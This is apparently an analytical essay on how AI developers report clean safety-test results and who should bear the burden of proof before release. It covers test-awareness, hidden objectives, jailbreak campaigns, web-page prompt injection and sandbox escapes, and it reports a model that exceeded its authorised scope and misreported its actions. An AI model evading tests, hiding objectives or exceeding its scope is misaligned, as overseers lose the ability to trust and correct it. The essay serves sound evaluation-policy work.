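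AI evaluators could adopt most of this now. An evaluator of Opus 5.5 might write that it spent 200 hours attacking the cyber filters using listed methods, that nothing came to its attention to suggest a critical-severity jailbreak as defined in a named document, and that a longer engagement might have found one. This statement would be much better than the one in the card and only slightly longer.

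The analogy fails on criteria. Under ISAE 3000, a practitioner can accept an engagement only if there are suitable criteria for judging the subject, and those criteria must be available to readers. Accounting rules specify, for instance, when a company may count a sale as income. AI evaluators mostly have no such agreed rules on how much help with a weapon is too much, or how hard testers must try to draw out an ability. A company's framework may supply a threshold, but the company wrote the framework itself. The analogy therefore works better for checking whether a company followed its own procedures than for checking whether a model is safe.

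An assurance conclusion comes from someone independent, while most statements in system cards come from the developer and are closer to what managers tell their auditor. Auditors also usually sample from a finite set of past transactions, whereas AI evaluators have to predict how a model will respond to requests nobody has written yet. Deception is less of a difference than it seems, because auditors also deal with people who hide things.

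### What nine disclosures left out

Kaur looked at how developers reported their tests in nine public documents, including OpenAI's GPT-4 report, three Anthropic cards, and papers on Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama models. The documents gave exact counts of both failures and trials for only one measured outcome. None of the nine reported how strongly results on similar prompts depended on one another.

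This was a preliminary review by one author, and the newest document dates from May 2025, so it doesn't measure current practice. Cunningham and colleagues' 2026 paper on Anthropic's filters, for example, reports the number of attempts and successes for each system. Some results are still reported without exact counts, though. Press reports of the sandbox results gave "more than 1,800 scenarios" and "3.1%", which is enough to estimate about 56 escapes but not to recover the exact number.

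Exact counts matter most when a percentage is close to zero. A failure rate reported as 0%, rounded to the nearest whole number, could mean no failures in 50 trials or two failures in 500. The 95% upper bound on the true failure rate is 5.8% in the first case and about 1.3% in the second, so the test with two failures provides stronger evidence of a low failure rate.

### Filling in the template

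Kaur proposes a 22-field reporting template that a developer would complete for each model and each category of harm before using a clean result as evidence of safety. The table shows the main fields completed for an invented test of 520 prompts (26 prompt templates with 20 variants each).

| Field | Entry for the invented test |
|---|---|
| Harm category and threat model | Help with fraud, sought by a user without technical skill |
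| Procedure | Fixed list of prompts |
| Trial unit | One prompt |
| Failures and trials | 0 of 520 |
| Answers sampled per prompt | 1 |
| Correlation within a template | 0.1 |
| 95% upper bound on the failure rate | 0.57% if prompts are independent; about 1.1% allowing for the templates |
| Success rate against a positive control | Not measured |
| Success rate against an acceptable system | Not measured |
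| Similarity of the prompts to real use | Not measured |
| Performance against new kinds of attack | Not measured |

The trial unit comes early because the rest of the arithmetic depends on it. If the 520 prompts came from a single adaptive campaign, they would count as one trial. Prompts that share a template are also correlated, so the 1.1% figure comes from a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary between templates and is the type of calculation Kaur recommends. Suppose an unsafe model fails on 1% of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.5%. If the prompts were independent, the clean result would divide the odds that the model is unsafe by about 14. With the correlation included, it divides them by only about 4.

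Another field gives the required strength of evidence, which Kaur derives from the losses caused by the two possible mistakes. Let L be the loss from releasing an unsafe model divided by the loss from needlessly delaying an acceptable one. Release is worthwhile if the odds that the model is unsafe, after the test, are at most 1/L. Those odds are the odds before the test, O₀, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, so the likelihood ratio must be at most 1/(L × O₀). If an unsafe release is a hundred times as bad as a needless delay, and the odds before the test are even, the likelihood ratio must be at most 0.01. A clean test would then need 915 independent prompts if unsafe models fail on 1% of them, and 9,204 if they fail on 0.1%, so the 520-prompt test is too small in either case.

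Developers would also have to enter the highest claim that the test supports. If they suspect that failures are too rare for any feasible test to detect, they would have to say so and name the other evidence they rely on. This is probably the most useful part of the template because it makes developers state a conclusion that readers can compare with the numbers.

Kaur says that none of the fields requires data a laboratory doesn't already have. This seems too optimistic, given the difficulties with acceptable systems and real attack data that Kaur acknowledges elsewhere. Many developers would have to leave several fields blank at first. Marking those fields "not measured" would still help readers who would otherwise assume that somebody had measured them.

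### Three versions of one sentence

Suppose a company wants to report the 520-prompt test with the sentence "our red team found no harmful outputs". The marketing department might turn this into an overclaim:

"Red-teaming confirmed that our model does not produce harmful outputs."

No test of 520 prompts could confirm this. The result is compatible with thousands of failures in a million similar requests. A more careful writer would describe only what happened:

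"We sent the model 520 requests for help with fraud and found no harmful answers."

This is accurate, and it already improves on the original by giving the number and the subject. But readers still have to work out what the result is worth, and most will overestimate it. A third version makes a claim that the test can justify:

"We sent the model 520 requests for help with fraud, written from 26 templates, and found no harmful answers. This is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1.1% on similar requests. We did not test against attackers who adapt their requests, or check how often this test catches a model known to fail."

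This three-sentence version makes it easy to see what to test next. If the company ran the same prompts on a model known to fail and caught the failure every time, it could replace part of the last sentence with that result. If the company considers a 1.1% failure rate unacceptable, the wording also shows that the test was too small.

### When wording becomes a legal risk

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Its long-standing policy requires a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim about a product before making it. How much evidence is reasonable depends partly on the harm a false claim would cause and on what experts in the field would expect. A company that says tests support a claim must have tests of that kind. The FTC also considers what a reasonable consumer would take a statement to mean, so a literally true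 statement can be deceptive if it implies something false.

The FTC has applied this to claims about AI. In December 2024 it accused IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software, of lacking adequate evidence for its claims that the software was free of racial and gender bias and that a photo or video couldn't fool it. The company settled. The claim about photos and videos is very similar to one an AI developer might make after red-teaming its safeguards.

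Launch pages probably carry more legal risk than system cards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) tells customers that Fable has "strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards", and says this is why the company can offer the model to everyone. The FTC could ask what evidence supports "strong". It would have a harder time challenging the statement that Anthropic has not found a critical-severity jailbreak, because a record of the search would support the literal claim. The FTC would have to show that reasonable customers took the statement to mean more, and that this affected their choices. California's SB 53 creates a similar legal risk for misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

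On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that the agency opened the inquiry in the summer. The inquiry concerns alleged unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers, according to an ABC News report carried in The Pulse of NH's *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The next day, Keith (2026) reported in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that the agency had not said whether it had found any violations.

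On 15 October, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that a spokesperson confirmed this. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports, citing Axios's unnamed source, that the FTC requested documents about security incidents and safeguards, some marketing materials, and content about privacy policies. The FTC also reportedly plans to seek testimony from top executives.

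The FTC's inquiry may not concern safety claims. A practice can be unfair even if the company makes no claim, for example if it carelessly lets its agents attack other people's systems. The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC may compare the companies' promises with their conduct. But only The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* states that the inquiry covers misleading claims about product safety, and it gives no source for this. No report says that the FTC is examining how the companies describe clean test results.

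Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer-protection law the day before the subpoenas were reported. According to The News International, the case concerns young people's safety and mental health on ChatGPT.

Legal pressure could improve or worsen the wording of safety claims. The legally safest wording often promises almost nothing, such as "we have not found evidence of" a problem, and gives no details that a court could later compare with events. A company that publishes its detection rate gives critics more to use against it than one that publishes only that phrase.

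### The case for hedging and secrecy

Developers have good reasons for some of their vagueness, because a number can mislead as badly as an adjective like "low", which at least doesn't look like a measurement. If a company published an upper bound of 0.57%, people would soon quote it as the model's failure rate in ordinary use. But the bound doesn't measure ordinary use, and it depends on the assumption that the prompts are independent.

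A verdict on a model also has to combine test scores, incidents, interviews with experts and the strength of the safeguards, and nobody has a reliable formula for doing so. Kaur wants numbers for each piece of evidence but leaves the problem of combining them to future research, and doubts that a strict method would work for real safety cases. A graded judgement with reasons may be the most honest summary available, provided that the company also gives the evidence behind it.

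Publishing test details can also do harm. Attackers could reuse successful prompts or learn which topics a filter handles badly. Developers who train on published prompts can make later models look safer without making them safer, so Kaur recommends that independent bodies keep some test sets private. Future models may also learn to recognize tests from published descriptions, a growing concern now that models such as Mythos 5.2 often suspect they are being tested. Companies also have commercial secrets to protect, and few customers would read 22 fields for every category of harm.

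These arguments justify withholding prompts, attack methods and the exact design of some tests, but not the number of trials, the number of failures, the hours spent, the version tested or the rate at which testers caught a known failure. An attacker would learn little from knowing that a team spent 200 hours and succeeded in nine of ten campaigns against a deliberately weakened model. A company could publish those figures in the card, give the prompts and transcripts to evaluators under confidentiality, and still use the adjective in the summary.

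## Who should have to prove what before release?

Whether a company may release a model depends on the burden of proof as well as on test results, even when those results are complete. The burden of proof determines who must show what, and how strongly, to get the decision they want. Most rules lead to the same decision when testers find a serious failure, but they can lead to opposite decisions when testers find none. A clean result allows release if someone must show danger to block the release, but it may not be enough if the developer must show that the model is safe.

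Legislators, companies and researchers have used or proposed five rules for deciding when a model can be released. The loosest lets a developer release a model unless someone finds a failure. Others require the developer to show that the model is safe, to present a structured argument for its safety, or to rely only on tests that would probably have caught a failure. The newest proposal would limit how far the law accepts tests of a model's behaviour as proof.

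### Release unless a failure is found

Most software and most AI models reach the public when their developers decide to release them. Neither the AI Act nor the American state laws make a developer wait for approval. Leaving the decision to developers can work well, as it did when OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra for overstepping its authorised scope. Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that testers had also found the model less honest than its predecessor about what it had done.

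But under this rule, a developer is more likely to be allowed to release a model if it tests less, and one that runs no tests will find no failures. A model that fails on 0.1% of harmful requests has a 59% chance of passing a test of 520 prompts and a 90% chance of passing one of 100.

The rule still suits harms that people notice quickly and can put right. If a chatbot sometimes insults customers, its developer will hear about it within days. But the rule is a bad one when the harm is help with biological weapons, because the first sign of failure could be an attack.

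American drug law once had a similar default. From 1938 a company had to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe, but it could start selling the drug if the agency didn't object within 60 days. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, repeatedly told the company that its evidence was inadequate, which restarted the 60 days each time. Thalidomide was not yet on general sale in the United States when doctors linked it to severe birth defects in thousands of babies elsewhere. Congress reversed the default in 1962, and since then companies have had to wait for the FDA's approval.

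### California's attempt to make developers show safety

In 2024 California's legislature considered a similar change for AI in Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes an early version. Before training began, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, it had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to one, allowing for a safety margin and for later modifications by other people. Hazardous capabilities included making it significantly easier to kill large numbers of people with a chemical or biological weapon, or to do $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer had to certify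 its determination under penalty of perjury.

A developer that couldn't make the determination could still train its model, but it had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down completely, write a safety protocol and test the model's abilities after training. The bill prohibited training or release only if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. The determination therefore exempted developers from these duties, and an amended text from that April, California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), renamed it a "limited duty exemption".

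The timing was awkward because a developer seeking the exemption at that stage had no model to test and had to argue from its plans and from earlier models. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee later proposed removing the exemption and requiring third-party audits from 2028.

The bill still required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that their models would not pose an unreasonable risk. On 15 August Wiener replaced this phrase with "reasonable care". In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin explains the change by saying that models can behave unexpectedly, nobody can foresee every harm, and reasonable care is the most common standard in existing law on liability for injuries. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, so this is the supporters' explanation of a concession.

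Critics had also objected that developers couldn't meet the old standard, and researchers at Caltech called the confidence it demanded "virtually impossible" to achieve. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* points out that the bill's text said reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty", and concludes that this misreading probably contributed to the phrase's removal. Brookings concedes that courts are more familiar with the reasonable care standard. Industry lobbying probably mattered too. IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* cites a TechCrunch report that many of the amendments followed suggestions from Anthropic.

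The change matters most when a careful company has only unreliable tests. Suppose a developer runs the best tests available, finds nothing, and knows that such tests miss half of all dangerous models. It has probably taken reasonable care, because a careful company could have done no more, but it can hardly claim reasonable assurance that the model is safe. The new wording therefore shifted most of the burden of weak tests from the developer to the public.

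The August amendments softened the bill in other ways. They removed the penalty of perjury, abolished the new agency that would have received the certificates, and limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Mowshowitz reassured readers in *Guide to SB 1047* that "No one ever has to 'prove' anything". Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September anyway. In his veto message, he mainly objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost instead of how people used them.

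SB 1047 never required developers to prove that a model is harmless, which critics rightly said no developer can do. A more serious weakness was that the bill did not say how much evidence was enough to "reasonably exclude" a danger. Two developers with the same clean test results could have reached different conclusions about whether they had met that standard, and a court would have had to choose between them after something went wrong.

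### Make the developer argue its case

One way to fill this gap is to require the developer to set out its reasoning in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context", and traces them to safety-critical industries. Engineers often write them in three parts: a claim, which may be true or false; evidence, such as a test result or other fact that bears on the claim; and an argument explaining why the evidence supports the claim.

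The UK AI Security Institute helped to develop a template for one kind of safety case, in which a developer argues that a model lacks the ability to do serious harm. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) presents the template for hacking. The developer's main claim is that the model's abilities pose no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. The developer supports this claim with a list of risk models, each describing who might attack what and how the AI would help. For each risk model, the developer chooses proxy tasks, which are simpler tasks that a model would have to manage if it could help with the real attack. The developer then describes the test conditions and reports the scores.

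For example, one risk model might be a beginner breaking into a small company's network. The proxy task could be finding a known weakness in each of 50 practice servers, and the evidence could be that the AI model succeeded on two. The developer must argue that the 50 servers resemble real ones, that an AI model that fails on them couldn't help the beginner, and that the list of risk models leaves out nothing important. In METR's example framework, by contrast, a developer can make all these inferences without anyone having to defend them.

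Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are reasons a step might fail even though the evidence is accurate. A defeater for the practice servers might be that the testers gave the model worse tools than a criminal would, or that the model failed on purpose. The developer has to answer each defeater with more evidence, weaken the claim, or admit the remaining doubt.

A safety case can also show which clean results depend on other claims. Mowshowitz describes the four claims that Apollo Research will check at OpenAI over four months: that training didn't reward models for subverting safeguards, that strong tests and red-teaming don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo should examine the claim about detection first, because if it is false, finding no attempts during internal use is almost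 no evidence that there were none.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation even earlier than release. Developers would have to produce it before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run, a type of training in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally the documentation would amount to a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that "an aspirational north star" and doubts that developers can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

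*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜 on the proposal, says the documentation would cover alignment training, the sealed environments in which models run, and live monitoring. A second team member would write a dissent report looking for holes in the case, and the training team would have to respond. The case would then go to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, any of whom could veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, staff would pause every run that depended on it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could advance from one stage to the next.

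A safety case can still become a justification for a decision that people have already made. The Royal Air Force had a safety case for its Nimrod aircraft when one caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the dangers that caused the crash.

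OpenAI's dissent report and vetoes are sensible protections against this, but the dissenter and the people with vetoes all work for the company that wants to train the model. The outside assessors would be better placed to object, but they have no veto. A safety case also doesn't set a pass mark, so someone still has to decide how much of the doubt it reveals is acceptable.

### Count a clean test only if it could have found the failure

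Drug regulators have answered part of that question. They don't accept a trial that was too small, even if nobody in it was harmed. In 2008, for example, the FDA told companies developing diabetes drugs that their trials had to rule out an 80% increase in heart risk before approval, and eventually a 30% increase. Kaur draws the same lesson from the history of drug approval, arguing that a trial supports a claim only in proportion to its power to detect the effect.

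Kaur's version for AI is the threshold from the reporting template, 1/(L × O₀), in which L is the cost of an unsafe release divided by that of a needless delay, and O₀ is the odds that the model is unsafe before the test. The threshold comes from comparing expected losses. Let P be the probability that the model is unsafe, given the test result, and count losses in needless delays. Releasing the model then costs P × L on average, and waiting costs 1 − P. Release is the better choice when

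P × L ≤ 1 − P.

The odds after the test, P/(1 − P), must therefore be at most 1/L. These odds equal the odds before the test, O₀, times the likelihood ratio of the result, so the likelihood ratio must be at most 1/(L × O₀).

With L at 100 and even odds, the threshold is 0.01. If an unsafe model fails on a share p of independent prompts and an acceptable model fails on half that share, n prompts without a failure give a likelihood ratio of [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]^n. This ratio falls to 0.01 after 915 prompts if p is 1%, as given earlier, but only after 92,097 if p is 0.01%. Under this rule, a developer couldn't treat a test of 500 prompts as sufficient in either case.

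The formula is easy to abuse, however, because somebody has to choose the odds and the costs. A developer that believes its model has a 1% chance of being unsafe would set O₀ at 1/99. With L still at 100, the threshold rises to 0.99, and two clean prompts are enough when p is 1%. A slightly more confident developer wouldn't need to test at all. The cost ratio that makes sense for the developer can also be much lower than the one that makes sense for the public, because a delay costs the developer money, while most of the harm from an unsafe release falls on other people.

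A regulator would therefore have to set both numbers for each kind of harm and apply them to every developer. Developers should also commit in advance to the failure rate they want to detect, the method for choosing prompts, and the result that would lead to release. Kaur recommends this sort of pre-registration, which keeps a developer from changing the criteria after seeing the result.

### What aviation learned about the limits of testing

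The number of prompts needed to show a low failure rate grows quickly as that rate falls, and aviation reached the limits of testing long ago. Regulators want any failure that would bring down an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Butler and Finelli (1993) concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no feasible amount of testing could establish such a rate for software. By the rule of three, a test would have to run for three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years, or 340 years with a thousand copies running at once.

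Butler and Finelli also examined systems that combine several separately written programs. If the programs fail independently, the chance that they all fail together is tiny, because their failure rates multiply. But experiments can't confirm independence at such low rates, because testers would have to observe how often all the programs fail together. AI developers have the same problem when they rely on several layers of protection, such as sealed environments and monitoring. If three layers each missed one dangerous action in 1,000, independently, all three would miss one in a billion. A developer can test whether each layer misses one in 1,000, but not whether the misses are independent. In OpenAI's July incident, the sealed environment had flaws while the monitoring was off.

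Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that if a program has run for t hours without failing, and engineers knew nothing about its failure rate beforehand, it has only about an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. If every failure rate λ is equally plausible at the start, then after t hours without failure the probability density of λ is t × e^(−λt). The chance of surviving another t hours is the integral of t × e^(−λt) × e^(−λt) over all λ, which is t/(2t), or one half. Similarly, a model that has passed 100,000 independent prompts has about an even chance of failing at least once in the next 100,000.

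Engineers usually know something beforehand, and aviation regulators rely heavily on that knowledge. They examine how a company wrote and checked its software, including whether it traced tests to each written requirement and whether the tests exercised the whole program. This approach is harder to apply to a language model, because no engineer wrote the rules it follows.

Unlike aircraft software, AI models may recognise when they are being tested. Kaur points out that if a model adopts a single strategy whenever it infers that it is being tested, all the evidence depends on that one choice, and more tests add little. Suppose three in ten dangerous models would recognise the tests and behave well throughout, while acceptable models always pass. A dangerous model then has at least a 30% chance of a clean result, however many prompts testers send. A clean result can therefore improve the odds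 that a model is acceptable by a factor of at most about 3.3, and the threshold of 0.01 is out of reach.

### Cap what behavioural tests can prove

That limit is a good argument for the rule Seth and Sankarapu propose in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026). They want laws to state what red-teaming and other tests of behaviour can establish. They think these tests are often good enough to show whether a model can do a particular task or treats groups equally on specified measures. For claims that a model has no hidden objectives or won't deceive its overseers, they want the law to demand a different standard of evidence, because a model that hides an objective during testing leaves the same record as a model without one.

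That is true only of a model that hides its objective perfectly. In AuditBench, an investigator that only chatted with the models found their hidden behaviours in about a third of runs. A sensible cap would therefore be higher than zero, but Seth and Sankarapu don't suggest a number. A regulator could set one by estimating how many dangerous models would pass every test. If the estimate were three in ten, a clean behavioural record could lower the odds that a model is dangerous by a factor of 3.3 at most, and the developer would need other kinds of evidence to lower them further.

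Seth and Sankarapu base their case partly on a review of 21 laws, codes and guidelines. They colour-code them by whether independent evaluators could check the relevant safety claims with the access they have now. Three are red, including California's SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, and 16 are amber. Singapore's testing scheme, AI Verify, is partly green because outsiders can test most of its claims. A United Nations resolution has no colour.

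The coding has several faults. Only four of the 21 entries were checked against the original legal text, and one of those, SB 53, is wrongly listed as having no civil penalties. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The check on whether different coding would change the results counts SB 1047 twice among its four red entries. A UAE strategy from 2017 is counted among the instruments adopted after 2019.

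Seth and Sankarapu's reading of SB 53 is also doubtful. They colour it red because they take it to require claims such as the absence of hidden objectives, but it requires developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and what they found, not to show that no such risk exists. Seth and Sankarapu concede that many instruments may deliberately require a responsible process instead of a verified outcome. Their review is therefore weak evidence that laws demand the impossible. The argument about hidden objectives doesn't depend on the coding and still holds.

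They propose evidence from inside the model as an alternative. Both work at Lexsi Labs, and any laboratory that supplied such evidence would gain if regulators expected it. In their favour, they ask for a voluntary trial rather than a legal duty, and they list results that would change their minds, such as ordinary evaluators routinely catching hidden objectives before release.

In the trial, a developer would make a claim about its model and support it with three tests. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal signals, would predict whether the model was about to behave as claimed. Activation patching, which replaces some of those signals to see what changes, would identify the parts of the model responsible. A comparison of the model before and after safety training would show whether the mechanism came from that training. An outside evaluator would repeat all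 three tests in a secure computing environment, compare the results with minimum scores set in advance, and publish them even if they fell short.

Internal evidence can be strong. Seth and Sankarapu cite probes, developed by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in 2025, that caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. If such a probe did not flag an answer, the odds that the answer was deceptive would fall about twentyfold. But the researchers trained and tested the probes on kinds of deception they already knew about. Like any clean result, a probe's finding nothing is only useful if the probe would have detected the deception actually present, and nobody can train or test a probe on examples of a hidden objective that nobody has thought of.

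The trial also wouldn't test the most important claim, which is that internal evidence can rule out hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu limit the trial to behaviour that an evaluator can check on a set of examples, such as whether a model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons. Ordinary tests already provide some evidence about that. A successful trial would still be useful because it would show that outsiders can reproduce internal evidence.

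Seth and Sankarapu also cite an exercise in which teams with tools for examining a model's internals did better at finding a hidden objective than a team without them. They say the losing team also lacked access to the training data, so the tools may not explain the difference. Secure environments can currently handle models with up to about 70 billion parameters (the learned numbers in a model), but the most demanding checks on models above about 400 billion are still not feasible.

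Evidence from inside a model can't yet show on its own that the model has no hidden objectives, so a cap on behavioural tests would leave developers unable to justify that claim. Seth and Sankarapu accept this, and suggest that laws should require narrower claims if internal evidence can't be made reliable. That is more honest than accepting weak evidence for a strong claim, but it doesn't make a hidden objective any less dangerous, and the regulator still has to decide whether the model may be released.

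### One test record under three rules

An invented example helps show how the rules differ. Suppose a company wants to release a coding assistant with a filter meant to stop it from helping with computer break-ins. Testers sent 520 harmful requests and got no harmful answers. A two-person team attacked the filter for two weeks and found no universal jailbreak. Similar teams had earlier run the same two-week campaign five times against an older filter known to be weak, starting afresh each time, and had broken it four times. All the tests used a version without web access, but the product will be able to read web pages.

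| Rule | Decision | What would change the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Release unless a failure is found | Release now | Finding a failure |
| Safety case | Release without web access, or test that feature first | Evidence that web pages can't get instructions past the filter |
| Stated detection power | Wait | Two more clean campaigns |

Under the first rule, the campaigns against the old filter make no difference. The company could have released the assistant without ever running them.

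Reviewers of a safety case would notice the web access, because the company has to argue that the tested version resembles the product. A web page could contain hidden instructions to the assistant, and nobody has tested whether the filter would catch them. Reviewers might also question whether one clean campaign is enough, but the rule contains no number to compare it with.

The detection-power rule can be used to work out how much testing would bring the odds that a filter is unsafe below the earlier threshold of 0.01. If an unsafe filter fails on 0.1% of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.05%, passing all 520 prompts multiplies the odds by 0.77. Suppose a red team would break 80% of unsafe filters and 10% of acceptable ones. A campaign that finds no break then multiplies the odds by 0.2/0.9, or 0.22. Together, the two results reduce even odds to 0.17, which is 17 times the threshold. Two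 more clean campaigns would bring the odds to about 0.0085, just under it.

The 80% figure is uncertain, because after four successes in five campaigns the company can be 95% confident only that the true detection rate is above about 34%. At that rate it would need 14 clean campaigns instead of three. If teams broke the old filter in 16 of 20 campaigns, the lower limit would rise to about 60%, and six clean campaigns would be enough. The company could reuse that measurement for similar filters later.

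The detection-power rule would not have revealed the gap in web access, because its figures describe only the version the company tested. A regulator could require a safety case that includes the stated detection power as evidence.

### Reopen the decision after one confirmed failure

Any of these rules can result in the release of an unsafe model, so each needs another rule for what happens afterwards. A sensible one is to reopen the release decision after a single confirmed failure of a kind that the decision-makers assumed would not happen. A failure should count as confirmed once someone other than the finder has reproduced it on the released version.

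Suppose the coding assistant has passed three campaigns and the odds that its filter is unsafe are 0.0085. A new team then breaks the filter. A break is eight times as likely with an unsafe filter as with an acceptable one, so the odds rise to about 0.07, nearly seven times the limit. The company would have to either restrict the assistant, or repair the filter and test it again.

A decision can be reopened without withdrawing the model. Automatic withdrawal would give competitors and vandals a way to remove a product and the developer a reason not to look for failures. The early version of SB 1047 was stricter about the developer's own mistakes. A developer that made a positive safety determination wrongly but in good faith would count as complying if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met its other duties.

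OpenAI has followed something like this rule internally. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how employees using a model trained for long tasks saw failures that pre-deployment tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. It published this account on 20 July, a day before it disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. The new tests covered failures that staff had seen, but the next incident had a different source.

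### Delay, cost, incumbents and immature methods

OpenAI acknowledges that its new requirements delay releases, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports significant costs and delays to the company's research. Delay can also do harm, such as by keeping a better security tool from the people defending hospitals. Kaur's formula allows for this through the cost ratio, L. Because the number of prompts depends on the logarithm of L, even a big change in the cost of delay has a moderate effect. If a needless delay were ten times as costly, L would fall from 100 to 10, and the test for a 1% failure rate would shrink from 915 prompts to 458.

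Testing is usually cheap compared with training. In the example, two people working 40 hours a week would spend a combined 1,280 hours on three clean campaigns and five against the old filter, which is less than one person's working year. Continuous safeguards cost more. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds about 20% to the computing it monitors. But a company pays for monitoring mainly because a clean test isn't enough, so the expense comes as much from weak evidence as from strict rules.

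A careful company can also lose ground to a less careful one. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cites the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards. OpenAI proposes that developers show sufficient safeguards before building models beyond agreed levels of ability. This would put the burden of proof on developers, as SB 1047 would have. However, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, notes that the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do.

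Common standards raise the suspicion that large companies want rules that smaller rivals can't afford. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) sets out OpenAI's request for mandatory national rules, and Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027. The suspicion is reasonable, because a fixed testing cost is harder for a small firm to afford, and companies that write the standards can base them on their own methods. OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but InfoCom reports that the company's published perplexity values come from its own code and that outsiders can't verify them.

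Exempting smaller developers answers only part of this objection. The later version of SB 1047 applied to models that cost at least $100 million to train, so most firms would have been exempt. But removing the limited duty exemption would have hurt covered companies that were well behind the leaders, because they could no longer claim before training that their models would be too weak to be dangerous. Sharing the expensive parts of testing would help these companies more. A public institute could keep models and filters with known flaws, measure how often evaluators catch those flaws, and let every developer use the results. That would also make the institute, rather than the developers, responsible for one of the most important figures.

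The hardest objection to requiring this evidence before release is that the methods aren't ready. Nobody has good figures for how often red teams break acceptable systems, few developers publish detection rates, and evidence from inside models is still experimental. A regulator that demanded all of this tomorrow might block every advanced model, including many harmless ones. But immature methods also make clean results less trustworthy, so they don't justify relying on those results more. Until the methods improve, many decisions will depend on whether the default is to release or restrict a model when the evidence is inconclusive. The severity of the possible harm is a better basis for that default than the convenience of the test. A chatbot that might be rude can be released before this evidence exists, but a developer whose model might help someone start an epidemic should have to restrict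 access until it can say how often its test would catch that ability.
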